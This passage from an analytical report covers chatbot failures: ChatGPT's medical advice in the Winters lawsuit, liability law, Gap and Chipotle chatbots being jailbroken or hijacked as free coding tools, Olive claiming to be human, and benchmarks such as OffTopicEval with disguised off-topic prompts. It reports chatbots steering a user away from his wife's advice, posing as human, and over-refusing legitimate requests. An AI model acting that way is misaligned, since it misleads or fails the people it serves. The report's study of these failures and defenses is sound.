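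Whether people act on the advice is harder to observe. Bean and colleagues recorded what participants chose on a form, not what they would do with a real headache. Winters says he followed ChatGPT's instructions faithfully. His messages from the time may support this, because in them he reported back on his exercises.

Winters had people around him who could have checked ChatGPT's answers. Members of his church urged him to go to hospital, and his wife is a registered nurse. According to Tech Justice Law, ChatGPT told him that it made sense that he could not explain his condition to her. The day after the embolism, it suggested that her advice to attend a rehabilitation programme might not be safe for him. If the messages mean what his lawyers say, the chatbot gave a wrong answer and also weakened the influence of people who might have corrected it.

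The number of injuries depends on how often the chatbot gives bad advice, how often users follow it, how often someone overrules it, and how often the resulting delay does harm. Suppose 1,000 people with a medical emergency ask a chatbot, and it tells half of them to wait. If one in five of those follows the advice, and half of those who follow it have nobody to overrule it, 50 people will delay their care. If only one in fifty follows it, the number falls to five. Neither experiment measured how often people who were really ill followed the advice or had someone to overrule it.

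Lawsuits cannot supply the missing figures. ArentFox Schiff counts more than 24 suits against chatbot developers over about 18 months, many of them about suicide or emotional dependence rather than medical advice. Winters's lawyers say more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health. Dividing one number by the other wouldn't give a meaningful rate of harm, because many injured people never connect their injury with a chatbot, have no record of the conversation or cannot find a lawyer. The cases also leave out anyone whom a chatbot sent to hospital in time, and they don't show what claimants would have done without one. Some people would have stayed at home after an ordinary web search, since the control group in the Oxford experiment also underestimated urgency.

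### What the EU's new liability rules cover

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs on the user's device or the supplier's servers, and includes AI systems. It excludes free and open-source software unless it is supplied as part of a business.

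The directive imposes strict liability, the standard that the Hangzhou court refused to apply to a chatbot. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use and any specific needs of its intended users. A company therefore cannot rely on a warning alone if it can foresee that people will ask for medical advice anyway. The case of Tessa shows why the needs of intended users matter, since it was meant for people who had or feared an eating disorder.

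A patient with a few screenshots would struggle to prove that a language model is defective, so the directive offers some help. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect, its causal link to the damage or both, as long as the claimant shows they are likely. The company may then rebut the presumption. It can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, although member states may restrict this defence.

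Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, or the loss or corruption of data they did not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, so it would not have helped Jake Moffatt or the Munich publishers. National law may still provide other remedies.

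The most important uncertainty is whether a medical answer counts as software or as information. Under the directive's introductory text, information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. An Austrian newspaper recommended treating pain with grated horseradish and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

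A chatbot company could compare its answers to that column. The comparison is imperfect because a newspaper prints the same text for everyone, whereas a chatbot generates a reply from the symptoms a user describes. A claimant could argue that the defect is the software's failure to recognise an emergency, rather than the wording of its answer. For a product sold for health questions, the claimant's argument seems the better one, but the 2021 decision gives companies some support.

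### State suits over OpenAI's safety claims

American states have instead sued OpenAI over what it told the public. In November 2026, California's attorney general accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to KSBY News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). In law, a public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as public health or safety. Florida's attorney general has sued under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Florida claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and bases its other allegations on information and belief.

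A state that sues under a consumer protection law generally does not have to prove that a particular answer injured a particular person, which is the hardest part of Winters's case. It does have to show that the company's statements or conduct were misleading or unfair, and this is difficult when the company's promises are vague. Winters's lawyers, who also accuse OpenAI of deception, quote its assurance that it continues "to enhance safety precautions", but that could be true even if its product still gave dangerous advice. They also cite OpenAI's description of a system that stops before giving a harmful answer. That claim is more concrete, and the lawyers say the system never interrupted Winters.

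Pennsylvania sued another company, Character.AI, in May 2026 over chatbot statements that are easier to disprove. The state alleges that the company's chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals and that one made up a licence number.

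## Gap and Chipotle: shop assistants drawn away from their task

People ask ChatGPT about almost anything, so a medical question is hardly off-topic there. A shop's assistant has a narrower job, such as helping a customer find jeans or track an order, but the model behind it can usually discuss far more. The shop therefore has to set limits and make sure they work.

### Gap's misconfigured guardrails

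The technology news site The Information reported in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that the clothing retailer Gap's website chatbot answered questions about intimacy products, sex toys and Nazi Germany in December 2025, soon after its launch. Gap had not meant it to discuss any of these topics. Sierra, the startup that supplied the software, apologised to Gap and blamed a "bad actor".

Sierra's head of communications, Rachel Whetstone, said this person had spent days trying to jailbreak the assistants of more than a dozen Sierra clients, according to EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*. Jailbreaking a model means talking it out of its restrictions. Whetstone said Sierra's abuse detection had stopped every attempt except the one on Gap, which it missed because the guardrails on Gap's chatbot were misconfigured. The guardrails are now configured correctly,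 and the chatbot stayed online.

By contrast, Chai writes in *The Gap incident* that users simply asked off-topic questions and that there was no sophisticated hack. Both sides have a commercial interest. Sierra looks better if a determined attacker caused the trouble, and Chai does product marketing for another AI vendor, delight.ai.

The two accounts may both be true, because one is about intention and the other about method. Someone who tries a dozen companies' chatbots in a few days is probably not there to shop. But if Gap's guardrails were not working, a plain question may have been enough, and any curious customer could have got the same answers. Only the prompts could show how much persuasion it took. In either case, Gap or Sierra could probably have found the mistake before launch by asking the chatbot a few questions unrelated to clothes.

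### Chipotle's ordering bot

In March 2026, a screenshot spread online that appeared to show Pepper, the chatbot of the American restaurant chain Chipotle, answering a coding question. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treated the exchange as genuine based on a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, and said Chipotle had since fixed the problem. Hooda runs Docket, a company whose tools for testing AI agents the article recommends.

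Chipotle's external communications manager, Sally Evans, told CIO.com that the viral post was Photoshopped and that "Pepper neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code". According to the magazine's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), Evans did not reply when asked what technology Pepper used or why Chipotle believed the image was fake. The person who seems to have posted it first did not answer messages either, so nobody has confirmed that the image is authentic.

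The denial became harder to accept in June. CX Foundation had described a person typing questions into a chat window, but a developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how to use Pepper from other software. Another developer, Rob Dezendorf, built on this to connect Pepper to OpenCode, a free programming tool, and called the result ChipotlAI Max. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that more than 800 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub by early June, and that Chipotle quickly changed its system to block this use.

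Gizmodo also says that Pepper, which dates from 2020, runs on Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPSoft, not on ChatGPT. Chipotle once described Pepper as part of its "artificial intelligence suite", in a statement quoted by the Daily Dot. That does not contradict Evans, because the phrase also covers older, non-generative methods. But a system that only picks from prewritten replies cannot write new code, so if ChipotlAI Max worked as its makers describe, Pepper must have given access to a generative model by June. Chipotle may have added one after Evans's statement in the spring, or Evans may have been wrong. Neither possibility would prove the March screenshot genuine, since people can fake a picture of something that a chatbot can do.

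The evidence about Amazon is better. Users posted examples of its shopping assistant writing code to generate the Fibonacci number sequence and giving a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese. CIO.com got similar results in its own test. The recipe is borderline off-topic, because Amazon sells pasta and cookbooks.

### Whether using a free assistant this way is illegal

Some people online suggested that ChipotlAI Max broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US federal law that prohibits unauthorised access to protected computers. Legal experts told Gizmodo that this was highly unlikely, because Chipotle offers Pepper to the public for free. Joseph DeMarco, a privacy and cybercrime lawyer, said that nobody had guessed a password, and compared the project to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco.

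That comparison suits someone who types a coding question into the chat window better than it suits ChipotlAI Max, because Dezendorf also published instructions for doing the same to other companies' chatbots and invited people to contribute. Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College in New York, sees the main legal risk in that invitation, because it could help to prove intent in a case under the Act and because every company whose chatbot somebody adds might also sue.

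Chipotle could also sue for breach of its terms of use, which forbid users to "alter or modify" its services except where the intended purpose reasonably requires it. Lev-Aritz thinks routing a customer-service chatbot into a programming tool falls outside that exception. But Chipotle would have to show how much it lost, which is difficult because the service is free to everyone and, in Lev-Aritz's view, the project barely affected the company's costs. The clause would probably not apply to someone who only types a question into the chat window, since they do not alter anything.

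Dezendorf was less confident than the lawyers. "It's definitely not legal," he told Gizmodo, though he had hoped Chipotle would find the project funny and offer him a marketing deal. The company had neither contacted nor sued him when the article appeared.

### What the computing costs

Companies that rent a language model often pay by the token, a chunk of text that is on average a little shorter than a word. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, estimates that a question about an order or opening hours uses 200 to 300 tokens and a programming task more than 2,000. He thinks that if 5% of a chatbot's traffic came from "freeloaders" with unrelated tasks such as programming, the company's AI budget would have a serious and unexplained shortfall. Sanchit Vir Gogia, of the analyst firm Greyhound Research, says that 5 to 8% of traffic could account for a quarter or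 more of the spending on running the model.

The following hypothetical bill is for 100,000 requests a month, 5% of them off-topic, at a single price of $10 per million tokens. The token counts are based on Kale's estimates. Real prices vary widely between models.

| | Requests | Tokens per request | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 95,000 | 250 | 23.75 million | $237.50 |
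| Off-topic requests | 5,000 | 2,000 | 10 million | $100.00 |
| All requests | 100,000 | | 33.75 million | $337.50 |

These figures support Gogia's proportion, since the off-topic requests account for 30% of the bill. But the company would have paid $250 if all 100,000 requests had been ordinary questions, so the off-topic ones added only $87.50 a month. At ten million requests a month, they would add $8,750, which a company of that size would notice but could easily afford.

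The percentage also depends on which tokens are counted. Kale's figures seem to cover only the conversation, but the model also processes the system prompt and any retrieved documents. If these add 3,000 tokens to every request, an ordinary question uses 3,250 tokens and an off-topic one 5,000. The total bill rises to $3,337.50 and the off-topic share falls from 30% to 7.5%, though off-topic questions still add $87.50.

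Programs that send requests automatically could run up a much larger bill. A programming tool may repeatedly send long files to the model while it works on one task. If 100 programmers each put 5 million tokens a day through a shop's chatbot, the shop would pay $5,000 a day at the same assumed price. An attacker could also send requests just to cost the shop money, which security specialists call a "denial of wallet" attack. ChipotlAI Max was therefore a more serious financial threat than the screenshots, even though it began as a joke.

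Other specialists quoted in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* doubt that companies will lose much. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asks why anyone would bother with a shop's chatbot when ChatGPT has a free version. Kale replies that free versions soon reach their limits on complex tasks, while customer-service chatbots often have no limit. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner says that most large organisations either have a flat-rate plan or run their own models, so extra requests would not cost them much.

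Preventing off-topic use also costs money. One proposal is to have a second model check every request. Even if each check used only 100 tokens, 100,000 checks would cost $100 at the assumed price, more than the $87.50 they could save. A cheaper model would reduce the cost of checking. Another proposal is to cap the length of each answer, but users can split a task into smaller parts, and a customer with a complicated problem may get an incomplete reply. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester recommends a small model that covers only the company's own subject, but concedes that hosting one privately is the most expensive option.

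*This problem might not need a solution* (2026) suggests that companies might do best to ignore the freeloaders and concentrate on serving customers. That is sensible for people who type the occasional coding question, but riskier for automated use. A company can restrict automated use fairly easily by limiting how many requests and tokens each user gets in an hour, and few genuine customers would reach such a limit.

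### Olive's mother

In February 2026, customers of Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, complained about its telephone assistant, Olive. It asked one caller for a date of birth and then started talking about how its mother was born in the same year. Others complained about fake typing sounds and "fake banter", and one wrote on X that Olive had claimed to be a real person and described memories of its mother's angry voice (RNZ, *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human*, 2026).

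Woolworths said that an employee had written the birthday replies several years earlier to make Olive more personable, and that it had now removed them because of the complaints. People might reasonably have blamed a language model, because the company had recently announced that it was working with Google to make Olive more capable. Olive has been in use since 2018, and Woolworths told the news agency AFP that many customers had liked its personality, according to eNCA's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human*. Woolworths' explanation fits the remark about the mother's year of birth. It fits the angry voice less obviously, though only one post mentions that.

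The callers had stayed on the subject and had not provoked Olive. They gave a date of birth because Olive asked for one, so a filter on customers' requests would have had nothing to block. Someone at Woolworths could have prevented the problem by rereading the old scripts.

Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, argues in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) that the episode is a sign of poor oversight rather than just a curiosity. Research generally finds that people like and trust chatbots with a name and a personality, but are more disappointed when these chatbots fail than when plainly mechanical ones do. Gal also reports that further testing found wrong prices for basic groceries. Those errors got less attention than the remarks about a mother, but they matter more to customers on a tight budget. Restricting Olive to groceries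 would not have corrected them, because they were on-topic.

### How much damage off-topic answers do

CX Foundation calls the Chipotle episode "a minor embarrassment" at most, because people joked about it and nobody was outraged. It considers an incident serious only when it involves prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. EMARKETER saw little fallout for Gap at the time, though it warned that such incidents can harm a brand. News reports mention no customer who lost money, and they do not describe either chatbot swearing or criticising its own company, as the delivery firm DPD's chatbot did in 2024.

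This view is persuasive for code and recipes. A correct Python program from a restaurant's chatbot doesn't harm the user who asked for it, and it costs the restaurant a few cents. An answer about Nazi Germany is a greater risk to a clothing brand, because a screenshot of a bad answer could spread widely. Even then, readers may blame the person who asked.

Strict limits can also embarrass a company. In 2025 the bank Virgin Money's chatbot objected to a customer's use of the word "virgin", which is part of the bank's name. Researchers have since measured how well models stay on topic without refusing legitimate questions.

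Off-topic answers are more concerning when they give advice the company is not qualified to give. After the Gap incident, a reporter for The Information tried the chatbots of two software companies. Glean, which makes AI search software, had a chatbot that recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a party of about 20 people. It also responded when the reporter asked for medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. The chatbot at AutoRabit, which helps developers manage code, was asked about psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, and suggested a smaller dose for first-time users.

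Neither company can have planned for such questions, so probably no doctor or lawyer had checked the answers. The reporter was only testing, and few people would go to a software company's website for advice about drugs. But someone harmed by following such advice would find it hard to recover damages. Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada partly because it was reasonable to trust an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares, and a court would be less likely to find it reasonable to trust AutoRabit's chatbot about mushrooms.

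## OffTopicEval: testing whether an assistant keeps to its task

The reporter tested two software companies' chatbots by hand and got advice about vodka and magic mushrooms. A few months earlier, in September 2025, Lei, Gumma and colleagues had first published *OffTopicEval*, a much larger test of the same problem. They used 21 assistants, each with a single job such as answering banking questions or booking medical appointments. They ran the assistants on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six closed models, which are available only through the developer's service.

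### Three sets of questions

Each assistant consisted of a language model and a detailed system prompt. BankHelper, for instance, was allowed to explain how to check a balance or activate a card, but not to give financial advice or discuss unrelated subjects. Its system prompt included sample answers and a polite sentence for declining other requests. No separate guardrail screened the messages, so the results measure how well the models followed their instructions unaided.

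Lei and colleagues gave every assistant three sets of questions:

- In-scope questions, 50 for each assistant. ChatGPT wrote them, and three people checked that they belonged to the assistant's job.
- Plain off-topic questions. These were 3,351 factual exam questions on subjects such as astronomy, accounting and world religions.
- Reworded off-topic questions. Another model rewrote the same exam questions to look like part of each assistant's work, so that a maths problem might resemble bank paperwork. The new wording also put pressure on the assistant to answer.

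The plain questions represent those a curious or confused customer might ask. Users disguise a question only on purpose, so the reworded questions test how well an assistant resists deliberate provocation, and they are close to prompt injection.

The score combines helpfulness and restraint:

> score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A is the percentage of in-scope questions that the assistant accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates on the two off-topic sets. The score is the harmonic mean of A and R, which stays close to the lower of the two. An assistant that answers everything or refuses everything scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

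Qwen-3 235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepted 99.05% of the in-scope questions in English. It refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic questions but only 28.70% of the reworded ones.

1. The average refusal rate is (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01.
2. The score is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77.

Without the reworded questions, the score would have been about 99.2, so a company concerned mainly with off-topic questions from ordinary customers would have had little reason to complain.

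### How often the models strayed

Lei and colleagues highlight three large open models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, which on average answered 12.24% of the plain off-topic questions they should have declined. The models answered 82.96% of the reworded questions, according to the paper's detailed results. The introduction mistakenly gives this figure as 70.72%, which is the drop in refusals in percentage points. Across the twelve open models in the main comparison, some of them small, the averages in English were about 30% for plain questions and 74% for reworded ones.

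The best closed models did much better, as these English results show.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Reworded off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67% | 98.86% | 37.32% | 79.90 |
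| GPT-4o mini | 64.76% | 97.62% | 92.68% | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |

Models with similar scores can have very different faults. Mistral 24B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite score almost the same, but Mistral refused more than a quarter of the in-scope questions, while Flash-Lite accepted nearly all of them and was easier to trick. Most shops would be better off with Flash-Lite, because they have many more genuine customers than people trying to trick the assistant.

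Models that write out their reasoning before answering did worse on average. In the Qwen-3 family, five of the seven models tested both ways scored lower with reasoning, and the 32B model fell from 71.61 to 34.17. Lei and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to reach the wrong conclusion and accept a disguised question. The other two models improved, and the 30B model rose from 65.10 to 88.64, higher than any other open model in the experiment. Those two had separately trained reasoning versions, while the other five were single models with reasoning switched on or off, so training may explain why the results differed.

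The questions were also tidier than those real users ask. Even the in-scope questions were multiple choice, and the three checkers replaced any that they did not all agree were in scope. This removed the borderline cases, where an assistant is most likely to turn away a genuine customer.

### Reminding a model of its instructions

Lei and colleagues suspected that a misleading message weakens the effect of the system prompt before it, so they added a reminder after the message. In one version, they told the model to forget the message's wording and focus on the system prompt. In another, they asked it to reduce the message to the shortest equivalent question before deciding whether to answer.

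The reminder about the system prompt raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from about 54 to 95 and Qwen-3 30B's from 65 to 92. Llama refused 85% of the reworded questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of the in-scope ones. Shortening the question raised Llama's score by only 23 points. GPT-5 gained about three points from either change.

The same reminder made other assistants refuse many more in-scope questions. Gemma-3 27B's acceptance rate for these questions fell from 74% to 37%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 97% to 57%. A company that copied the reminder because it worked for Llama could turn away almost half of its customers' in-scope questions. It would need to test the reminder on its own model with both in-scope and off-topic questions.

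Both reminders also required the model to write "yes" or "no" before answering. This requirement may account for part of the improvement, but the experiment did not test it separately.

A clear system prompt also helps. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of the plain off-topic questions when given only the first paragraph of its instructions and 71% when given all eight, though it did even better with six.

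Extra training gave mixed results. Lei and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 in-scope and off-topic examples, and both scored lower afterwards. Qwen-3 4B fell from 51 to 9 because it then refused almost nothing. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) had reported that models trained on a small set of artificial conversations in which the user wanders off the subject stayed on topic well compared with strong models of the time. The different training material may explain the contrast, but neither experiment tested this.

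### Tests in 2026

Newer models have replaced those in the experiment, and nobody appears to have published OffTopicEval results for the leading models of late 2026. Two related studies from 2026 test whether chatbots follow company rules about what they may discuss.

*COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on 5,920 requests to eight fictional organisations, each with lists of permitted and forbidden subjects. The models handled over 95% of straightforward legitimate requests correctly, but on average refused only 13 to 40% of the plainly forbidden ones. GPT-5 had the lowest refusal rate, 13%, although it had refused 98% of the plain off-topic questions in OffTopicEval.

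One likely reason is that the forbidden subjects were closer to the organisation's business. A car company's customer might well ask for a comparison with a rival manufacturer, whereas a question about astronomy obviously has nothing to do with cars. Choi and colleagues also used a different marking rule, which counted a reply to a forbidden request as correct only if the chatbot declined to give a substantive answer. If a customer asked for a comparison and the chatbot described only its own company's cars, the reply could be marked wrong even though it didn't mention a competitor. The low refusal rates therefore probably exaggerate how often the chatbots broke the rules.

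*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) tests more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on requests to which several rules apply at once. For example, a customer with diabetes might ask a food company's chatbot which lunch to choose. The chatbot may describe the products but must not give personal medical advice, so the right reply answers only part of the question.

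The five models tested made errors in 2.4 to 4.2% of cases when each request involved a single rule, and in 16 to 49% when the rules applied together. GPT-5.5 had the lowest combined-rule error rate at 15.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 18.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested in the wider comparison of nine models, got 27% wrong. The errors included both revealing information the chatbot should have withheld and withholding information it should have given.

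Liu and colleagues designed the requests to expose errors, so these figures do not show how often chatbots fail in normal use. The two chatbots they used for comparison failed 32% of the time on requests written with their method, and 4% of the time when a model wrote the requests from the company rules without it. The automated judge also missed about 30% of the errors that people found, so the failure rates on these requests are probably too low.

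Mixed requests are common, however, as 47.6% of 1,000 real exchanges with working chatbots involved more than one rule. These were about three times as likely to go wrong as the others. Liu and colleagues also put 30 difficult requests to each of three American city chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the 90 replies incorrect.

### A classifier built before launch

A company can put a classifier in front of the model to decide whether each request is on topic, rather than relying on the model to follow its instructions. A list of forbidden subjects is of limited use, because nobody can list everything a bicycle shop's chatbot should not discuss. Training the classifier on real requests is also difficult before launch, because the chatbot has no users yet.

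Singapore's Government Technology Agency, known as GovTech, found a way round both problems. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, describe a classifier that reads the request together with the system prompt. It can therefore recognise that a question about Python code is off-topic for a health-policy chatbot but not for a programming tutor. The developers built it in three steps:

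1. They defined an off-topic request as one that is irrelevant to the system prompt, and listed awkward cases such as very short messages and mixed languages.
2. They had GPT-4o invent over two million pairs of system prompts and user requests, half on topic and half off. Random seed words and varied settings kept the examples from becoming too alike.
3. They trained small models on some of these pairs to estimate the probability that a request is off-topic. One design turns the two texts into separate lists of numbers and compares them. The other reads both texts as a single passage.

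On 17,201 invented pairs not seen in training, the single-passage classifier caught 99% of the off-topic requests, and 99% of the requests it flagged were off-topic. GPT-4o, given only an instruction to decline such requests, caught 97%, but 6% of the requests it declined were legitimate. An older method, which measures the similarity of the two texts in each pair, caught 42%.

The classifier took about 0.03 seconds to check a request on a modest graphics processor, so it should cost much less to run than a second large language model. GovTech has used it internally since September 2024.

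Chua and colleagues acknowledge that invented requests may differ from real ones, that they worked mainly in English and that they had not yet extended the method to longer conversations. The last limitation is serious for customer service. If a shop's chatbot asks which colour a customer wants and the customer types "the second one", a classifier given only those words cannot determine what they are about.

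### How many customers a filter turns away

Half of GovTech's test requests were off-topic. A real shop gets far fewer, and this changes what the same accuracy means in practice.

Suppose a bicycle shop's chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 are off-topic. A filter catches 95% of the off-topic messages and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones. It therefore blocks 190 off-topic messages and 490 legitimate ones, so 72% of the messages it blocks are legitimate. If half of the 10,000 messages had been off-topic, only 5% of the blocked messages would have been legitimate.

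The same calculation gives the figures below for the methods GovTech compared, assuming each method would perform as well on the shop's messages as it did on the invented ones.

| Method | Off-topic messages stopped, out of 200 | Legitimate messages blocked, out of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-passage classifier | 198 | about 100 |
| GPT-4o mini asked to label each request | 198 | about 510 |
| GPT-4o told to decline off-topic requests | 194 | about 610 |
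| Similarity of the two texts | 84 | about 130 |

Even the best method would block one legitimate message for every two off-topic ones. If an off-topic request uses 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, blocking 190 of them saves the shop $3.80, which is less than it would lose if one blocked customer bought a bicycle elsewhere.

A company can adjust this balance by choosing how high the classifier's estimated probability that a message is off-topic must be before the message is blocked. Let p be that probability, M the harm from answering an off-topic message and F the harm from blocking a legitimate one. Blocking makes sense when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means p is greater than F / (F + M). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If blocking a legitimate message is nine times as harmful as answering an off-topic one, the threshold is 0.9.

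Chua and colleagues report that GovTech typically sets thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. But a classifier trained on equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic examples gives accurate probabilities only when real traffic is also evenly split. If 2% of messages are off-topic, a score of 0.5 corresponds to an actual probability of 2%, and a message scoring 0.98 is equally likely to be on-topic or off-topic. The bicycle shop should therefore set a much higher threshold than GovTech's or, as Chua and colleagues recommend, retrain the classifier on real messages after launch.

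### Blocking and redirecting

A false positive does less damage if the customer can recover from it. When a chatbot refuses a request, it can also explain what it is for and invite the customer to ask again.

Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, took this approach with a chatbot for Portugal's public services. The system searches the government's web pages for titles related to the question, and the model checks whether any match. If none do, the chatbot says the question is outside its field and suggests rephrasing it. In tests, it wrongly gave this reply to 6% of about 250 in-scope questions, close to the 5% in the bicycle shop example. It recognised 86% of 42 out-of-scope questions, which ranged from football results to booking a vet through the national health service.

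The invitation to rephrase gives a person with a legitimate question another chance, though it does not reduce the number of mistakes. The person may still give up if the second attempt gets the same reply.

Developers can also plan redirections for particular kinds of message. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), a toolkit for controlling chatbots, lets them write conversation paths in advance. The software matches each message to a path where it can, and otherwise the model generates the next step. A bicycle shop could write one path that steers homework requests back to bicycles, and another that directs anyone who mentions an injury to medical help. The second would be far more useful to an injured cyclist than a list of the shop's services.

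Redirecting also works for messages that mix on-topic and off-topic requests. If a customer asks whether a pump is in stock and also asks for a history essay, the chatbot can answer the first question and decline the essay. A filter that classifies the whole message has to let both requests through or block both.

### Is a harmless answer a safety failure?

Lei and colleagues call their subject "operational safety". They argue that an assistant "has fundamentally lost control" when it answers a forbidden but harmless question, and that this may be a warning of costlier failures such as Air Canada's.

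The comparison with Air Canada is weak because that chatbot's wrong answer was on-topic. Training a chatbot to refuse more could distract from checking whether its permitted answers are true.

A follow-up experiment with a human-resources assistant supports the argument better. After Llama-3.3 70B had answered one reworded question, its refusal rate in the next turn fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for reworded ones. One lapse can make others more likely, at least in some models, though Gemma-3 27B refused plain questions slightly more often afterwards. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) similarly found that models followed company policies much less well under deliberate pressure over several turns.

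However, the later questions in the follow-up experiment were also exam questions, so Lei and colleagues did not test whether a model that names the capital of Australia is also more likely to invent a refund or reveal a customer's data. Such a general loss of control seems doubtful, because Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain off-topic questions but refused 78% of the disguised ones.

An assistant that answers a forbidden question has failed to follow its instructions, and its developer has reason to find out why. Filters should be stricter for some subjects than for others. A bank could reasonably accept blocking some legitimate questions to keep its chatbot from giving investment advice, because a customer who followed that advice might lose their savings. It would gain almost nothing from an equally strict filter on geography questions.

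## Tay, DPD and Grok: offensive output with and without provocation

An assistant can cause trouble by ignoring its instructions, as when a bank's assistant answers an astronomy question, or by following bad ones. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, publicly praised Adolf Hitler after a software update changed its instructions.

An offensive reply depends on the user's message, the company's instructions and the model that turns both into text. One way to divide responsibility is to ask whether changing each of these in turn would have prevented the reply.

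### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had built in "a lot of filtering", run studies with varied groups of users and tested Tay under many conditions. It already had a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which some 40 million people were using.

Within a day of Tay's launch, a group of users had organised to make it post abuse. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay first repeated what people sent and later generated racially charged posts of its own. Repetition lets users choose what a chatbot posts, but a chatbot that has learned from abuse may also produce it for people who sent none. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times before Microsoft suspended the account. Even spread over a full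 day, that is more than one post a second, so staff could not have read each one before it went out.

Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" on a vulnerability it did not describe. But it had also expected Tay to improve by talking to more people, and a chatbot that learns from everyone will also learn from trolls unless something filters out their messages. Tay would probably have caused little trouble with friendlier users, so most of the moral blame lies with the people who organised the abuse. Microsoft nevertheless took "full responsibility" for failing to foresee the attack, which seems right because it had chosen both the design and the audience.

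### DPD

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a British musician, was trying to find a missing parcel using the chatbot of the delivery company DPD. The chatbot could not tell him anything about the parcel or pass him to a member of staff, according to Zeus News' *DPD customer service chatbot swears and calls company 'worst delivery firm'* (2024). He then began testing what else it would do.

TechInformed quotes the chatbot agreeing to be helpful "even if it means swearing". When Beauchamp asked it to recommend better delivery firms, it called DPD "the worst delivery service in the world". *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that it also wrote a poem about its own failings. Beauchamp still had not found his parcel, but his post about the conversation got more than 25,000 likes.

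DPD said it had used AI in its chat successfully for years and that an error had occurred after a system update the day before. It disabled the AI part immediately, according to Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer*. In its statement, DPD did not explain what the update changed. If the update weakened a rule or filter, the fault resembles Gap's misconfigured guardrails.

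Beauchamp asked the chatbot to swear, and a customer who only asked about a parcel would probably not have seen any swearing. But he was not part of a campaign, and the chatbot swore after little prompting. The swearing embarrassed DPD but did not hurt Beauchamp, because he had asked for it and found it funny. The failure that mattered to him was the chatbot's inability to help with his parcel.

### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

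Grok's instructions had already caused it to produce offensive output without provocation. In May 2025, when a user asked it to confirm baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, it replied with an explanation of "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim popular on the far right. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The replies stopped within a few hours.

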